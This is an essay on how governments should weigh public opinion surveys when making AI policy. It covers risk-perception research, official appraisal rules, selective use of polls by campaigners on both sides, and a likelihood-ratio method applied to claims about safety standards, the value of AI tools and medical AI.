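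One reason to give surveys limited weight is that a national poll leaves out people whom the policy will affect, such as children, future generations and foreigners who use the country's AI systems. Another is that people often know little about the subject and misjudge risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has made the best-known argument about such misjudgments, describes in *The Laws of Fear* (2001) how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with its own experts' in the late 1980s. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites, neither of which the experts rated "high". The public put indoor radon, which the experts did rate high, near the bottom. The agency noticed that its spending seemed to follow the public's list.

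Sunstein attributes many such errors to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues told people how many Americans died in motor accidents each year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The participants guessed too high for tornadoes, botulism and murder, which make the news, and too low for strokes, asthma and diabetes.

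Slovic argued that people have a "rival rationality" and consider things that a death toll leaves out, such as whether a risk is voluntary and whether it could kill many people at once. He did not conclude that officials should ignore the public. Joe Biden, then a senator, made a similar point at a 1994 hearing. He said Americans knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear power did but feared reactors more, and he called it presumptuous to assume that a cost–benefit analysis would change their values.

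Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) replied in *Fear of Democracy* to a book Sunstein published on the subject that year. They argued that people form views of risk that fit their picture of a good society, a tendency they call cultural cognition. If they are right, a government that replaces public fears with expert cost–benefit analysis overrides people's values as well as correcting their mistakes. They conceded that the best argument for Sunstein's approach might be that it overrides those values, since doing so could keep the law out of a bitter contest between ways of life.

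Sunstein (2006) answered in *Misfearing* that cultural cognition is itself a product of limited reasoning, partly because people pick up beliefs from those around them. Sunstein argued that officials should respect people's values, but that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact" (quoted in Cultural Cognition Project, 2016). Kahan and Slovic (2006) held in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular views of risk in this way.

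Sunstein's distinction between values and factual errors is useful but hard to apply to AI. Someone who overestimates tornado deaths can look up the number, but experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe. A review of Sunstein's earlier book *Risk and Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he must show that the experts are right as well as that the public is wrong, an objection that is stronger for AI than for radon.

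Experts have values too. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students in 2021 for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022). The students had just finished a graduate AI course, and most had worked in technical fields. Values such as individualism and egalitarianism were important influences on attitudes to AI. The students were more supportive of using AI than the public was, but no more supportive of regulating it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that limiting the debate to the most knowledgeable people could shut out those who see the most risk. The students were not leading authorities on AI safety, but the warning is reasonable because earlier research found that experts are especially tolerant of risks from technology in their own field.

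The public and AI experts mostly agree that AI needs more oversight. In a survey Pew published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults and 56% of AI experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. But far more experts (56%) than members of the public (17%) expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years. Because experts share the public's concern about too little regulation, a minister can't dismiss that concern as a mistake that expertise would correct.

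### What official appraisal rules say

UK officials who put a money value on a policy have instructions on how far to trust surveys. *The Green Book 2026* treats stated-preference surveys as a fallback, though the government still publishes HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) on how to carry them out.

The UK manual also allows officials to make decisions without a survey. For defence, they usually compare the costs of different ways to reach a goal, because they can't reliably put a price on peace. A department that treated preventing AI-enabled attacks as a national security matter might do the same. The manual also tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its costs exceed its measured benefits, since it may have other important benefits that can't be priced.

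In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) ordered a return to the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is the current guidance. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, experts objected that federal law requires peer review of such guidance, and nearly ten months later the government had not called for any. Economists use the 2003 version anyway. For instance, Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* cites it to criticise the EPA for leaving out the health benefits of cleaner air.

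Other things being equal, the 2003 circular recommends evidence from people's actual choices (revealed preference) over their survey answers (stated preference), because people live with the consequences of actual choices. It accepts surveys that remind people of their budgets, test whether they would pay more for a larger benefit, and ask about more than general attitudes, but a typical AI opinion poll does none of these things.

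Even an excellent willingness-to-pay survey may not help an American AI rule much at present. An executive order requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs. Because the order's limits apply only to costs, an AI testing rule that cost $1.5 billion would need $1.5 billion in savings elsewhere, whether households valued it at $2 billion or $20 billion. The order makes exceptions, including for national security rules and where the law requires otherwise.

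### How campaigners use AI polls

Official manuals say little about ordinary opinion polls, which mostly reach politicians through campaigners. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), by the consumer group Public Citizen, is a typical memo from supporters of regulation. It lists 24 sets of results and concludes that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". The results do not show this. The closest is a Future of Life Institute finding that 57% of adults opposed developing "expert-level AI" under current conditions. That total is made up of 40% who wanted to wait until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 17% who thought nobody should ever develop it.

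Public Citizen's memo lists 24 polling entries. Public Citizen calls the findings consistent across a decade of polling, though the oldest poll listed is from December 2021. Five of the entries come from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI. The memo's evidence that the public supports regulation is much better than its evidence that the public opposes AI itself.

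Campaigners can also choose which question to cite from a poll. In mid-2024 the AI Policy Institute asked voters about competition with China and shared the results with *Time*. Public Citizen cites a question on which 75% preferred a careful approach that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety laws, cites another in *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024), on which 50% preferred strict safety measures and 23% preferred racing ahead. More voters chose caution on both questions, but its support was 25 points higher on the one that mentioned terrorists.

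The Center for AI Policy argues that public support often comes before legislation, and gives marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance as examples. Congress has still not passed universal health insurance or term limits for its own members, which shows that a popular policy can go unenacted for decades.

Opponents of regulation use polls in the same way. In 2024, California legislators were considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, released a poll in which more voters opposed it than supported it. In the question, pollsters told voters that a new state agency would determine how companies could develop AI models, and that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines.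 But the bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small start-ups could afford. Supporters released polls showing large majorities for the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

A sponsor's interest in the result is a reason to read the questionnaire, but not to discard the poll. Some of the most useful results are ones the sponsor had no obvious reason to want. Public Citizen's list includes a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete in technology. In that survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

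### A procedure for weighing a survey

A survey deserves weight to the extent that it would have come out differently if the claim were false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, the probability of getting the result if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a minister thinks a safety law has an even chance of passing in a referendum, and then sees a poll in which most people support it.

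| Question in the poll | Chance of a majority if the law would win | Chance of a majority if the law would lose | Ratio | Minister's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions only benefits | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Gives ballot wording, cost and both sides' arguments | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |

The first poll barely changes the estimate, because almost any law would pass such a test. Ten more polls with the same wording would add little, since they would share the same fault. A memo that lists 24 results may therefore contain much less evidence than it seems to.

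Nobody knows these probabilities for real AI polls, so the calculation is mainly a way to think about the problem. Someone deciding how much weight to give a survey can go through four steps.

1. Write the claim in one sentence and decide whether it concerns public support, value in money or future behaviour. "Most people want this law" is a claim about support, while "this law would pass a referendum" is a forecast.
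2. Look for faults large enough to reverse that claim. A panel with too many AI users could easily turn 45% support into 55%, but is unlikely to turn a minority into 78%.
3. Find purchases, use or votes that test the same claim. Heavy use of chatbots, for example, doesn't test whether people want them regulated.
4. Decide whether the survey is strong enough to rely on, strong enough only to tip a close decision, or just a reason to find out more.

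The last step also depends on how serious a mistake would be. A company can try a new product based on a weak survey and withdraw it if it fails. A government should want better evidence before it makes a decision that is hard to reverse, such as Germany's closure of its nuclear plants.

### Claim one: most people want mandatory safety standards

The main dangers in claiming that the public supports mandatory AI standards are one-sided wording, an unrepresentative sample and a convenient choice of alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, mandatory standards beat both no regulation and a ban on more powerful AI by wide margins. Political scientists call an option that beats each of its rivals in a two-way vote a Condorcet winner. The standards' win therefore didn't depend on which of the two alternatives was offered, although the ban's popularity did depend on what it was compared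 with.

That survey used an opt-in panel and mentioned no drawback when it compared standards with no regulation. Other surveys avoid some of these problems. Respondents in the University of Maryland's informed poll backed mandatory tests after reading arguments against them, and the Gallup question mentioned slower development as a drawback. Surveys using probability samples also find large majorities in favor of more regulation in general.

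The survey evidence is strong enough to support the claim that most Americans want some mandatory safety standards, though no binding vote has tested it, since the data-centre votes were about local buildings. The evidence should at most tip a close decision when it is used to forecast that a particular law would win a referendum, because GM labelling was popular but still lost after an expensive campaign against it. The evidence doesn't show what the standards should contain or how much households would pay for them.

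### Claim two: AI tools are worth $172 billion a year to their users

This claim is about monetary value, so the survey's main faults are that its offers were hypothetical and its total depends on a few users. Using the median instead of the mean would cut the total to about $16 billion, while the Facebook experiments suggest that hypothetical answers may be too low. The survey is therefore decent evidence that users get more value from AI tools than they pay for them, but weak evidence for any particular total.

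For a policy decision, the useful question is how large a loss to users would change the answer. *The Green Book 2026* calls this kind of figure a switching value, and requires officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option. Take a testing programme that costs $1.5 billion a year and brings households $2.2 billion in benefits. It leaves a surplus of $0.7 billion, which the harm to AI users would have to exceed before the programme stopped being worthwhile:

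$0.7 billion / $172 billion = 0.4% of the tools' value, or
$0.7 billion / $16 billion = 4.4%.

The survey can't show whether a testing delay would cost users even 0.4%, so an official should treat the $172 billion as a reason to study the rule's cost to users, not as an estimate of it.

### Claim three: people will refuse AI in medicine

In a Pew survey from December 2022, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. A hospital could not safely conclude from this that patients would refuse such care, because patients accept many things that make them uncomfortable. "AI in medicine" covers everything from software that writes up a doctor's notes to a system that replaces the doctor. The survey is also old, and respondents had hardly any experience with tools like today's chatbots.

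People's behaviour already contradicts the broad claim. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, about two-thirds of doctors said they used some form of AI in their work, often in ways their patients would not notice. In a 2021 Axios poll on Public Citizen's list, more than 70% of respondents distrusted AI for driverless buses and aircraft autopilots, yet automated systems already did much of the flying on airliners and few passengers avoided flying because of it.

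Patients do show reluctance when they have a clear choice, though. In 2019 Chiara Longoni and colleagues reported that about 40% of students signed up for a free stress assessment when a person would make the diagnosis, and about 27% when a computer would. A drop of about a third would matter a great deal to a clinic, but it is far from general refusal.

The 2022 survey is therefore only a reason for a hospital to find out more. The hospital could better predict what patients will do by offering them a real choice, such as an AI consultation today or a doctor in three weeks, and recording what they choose. The survey deserves more weight as evidence of what people want. It suggests that patients may care about being told when a doctor uses AI, and a health ministry could ask them about that directly.

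### Aims and instruments

Surveys are most useful for choosing a policy's aims, such as how much delay to accept for greater safety. They are much less useful for choosing instruments, the legal and technical means of achieving those aims. One instrument is a compute threshold, which applies a rule only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Choosing between them requires knowing which models fall between the two numbers, how dangerous those models are and how quickly developers are learning to do more with less computation. Most survey respondents know none of this, so their answers would only be guesses.

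Licensing, which requires companies to get permission before they release a system, is easier to understand. Public Citizen cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 73% supported safety and security standards combined with approval by a government board before release. But the question covered two policies at once, and other answers cast doubt on how firmly people want government in charge. Dreksler and colleagues report that 63% of Americans thought government regulators did not understand new technologies well enough to regulate them.

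Their review also describes an international survey in which 67% of people thought governments and existing regulators should regulate AI, 67% favoured an independent regulator, 64% favoured regulation by industry, and 70% favoured regulation by government and industry together. An advocate of any of these arrangements could truthfully claim majority support, but the results give almost no indication of which one people would choose.

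Some details of a policy instrument do involve values. Legislators writing a licensing law have to decide whether companies must prove that a system is safe or regulators must prove that it is dangerous. They also have to weigh the risk of blocking a harmless system against the risk of approving a harmful one. Researchers can use surveys and deliberative polls to ask the public about these choices in plain language, and experts can then work out which threshold or test would deliver what people want. A government will get less useful answers if it asks the public to choose the threshold and experts to choose the aim.

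### The objection that lobbyists face no such test

Too much caution about surveys could give companies more influence over AI policy. If officials discount every survey for its wording, its sample and its hypothetical payments, they will rely more on lobbyists, whose claims they don't hold to the same standards. This is a real danger, especially for an issue like AI that most voters rank low among their concerns.

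A survey should still carry some weight after it is discounted. For example, a clear majority supports mandatory standards even after any reasonable correction. When careful surveys by sponsors with different interests agree on an aim, a minister who acts against that aim should explain why in public, as a trustee who will face the voters again.

Officials should also put lobbyists' evidence through the same four steps. A company that threatens to leave a country if a law passes is predicting its own behaviour, and it has more reason to exaggerate than a survey respondent does. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it stayed after the act became law in 2024.

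Cost estimates need the same scrutiny as polls. If a trade association says that safety tests would cost its members billions, officials can ask what those members already spend on testing their models before release, since the largest AI companies do some of this testing voluntarily. An estimate should count for little if its sponsor won't publish the calculation behind it.
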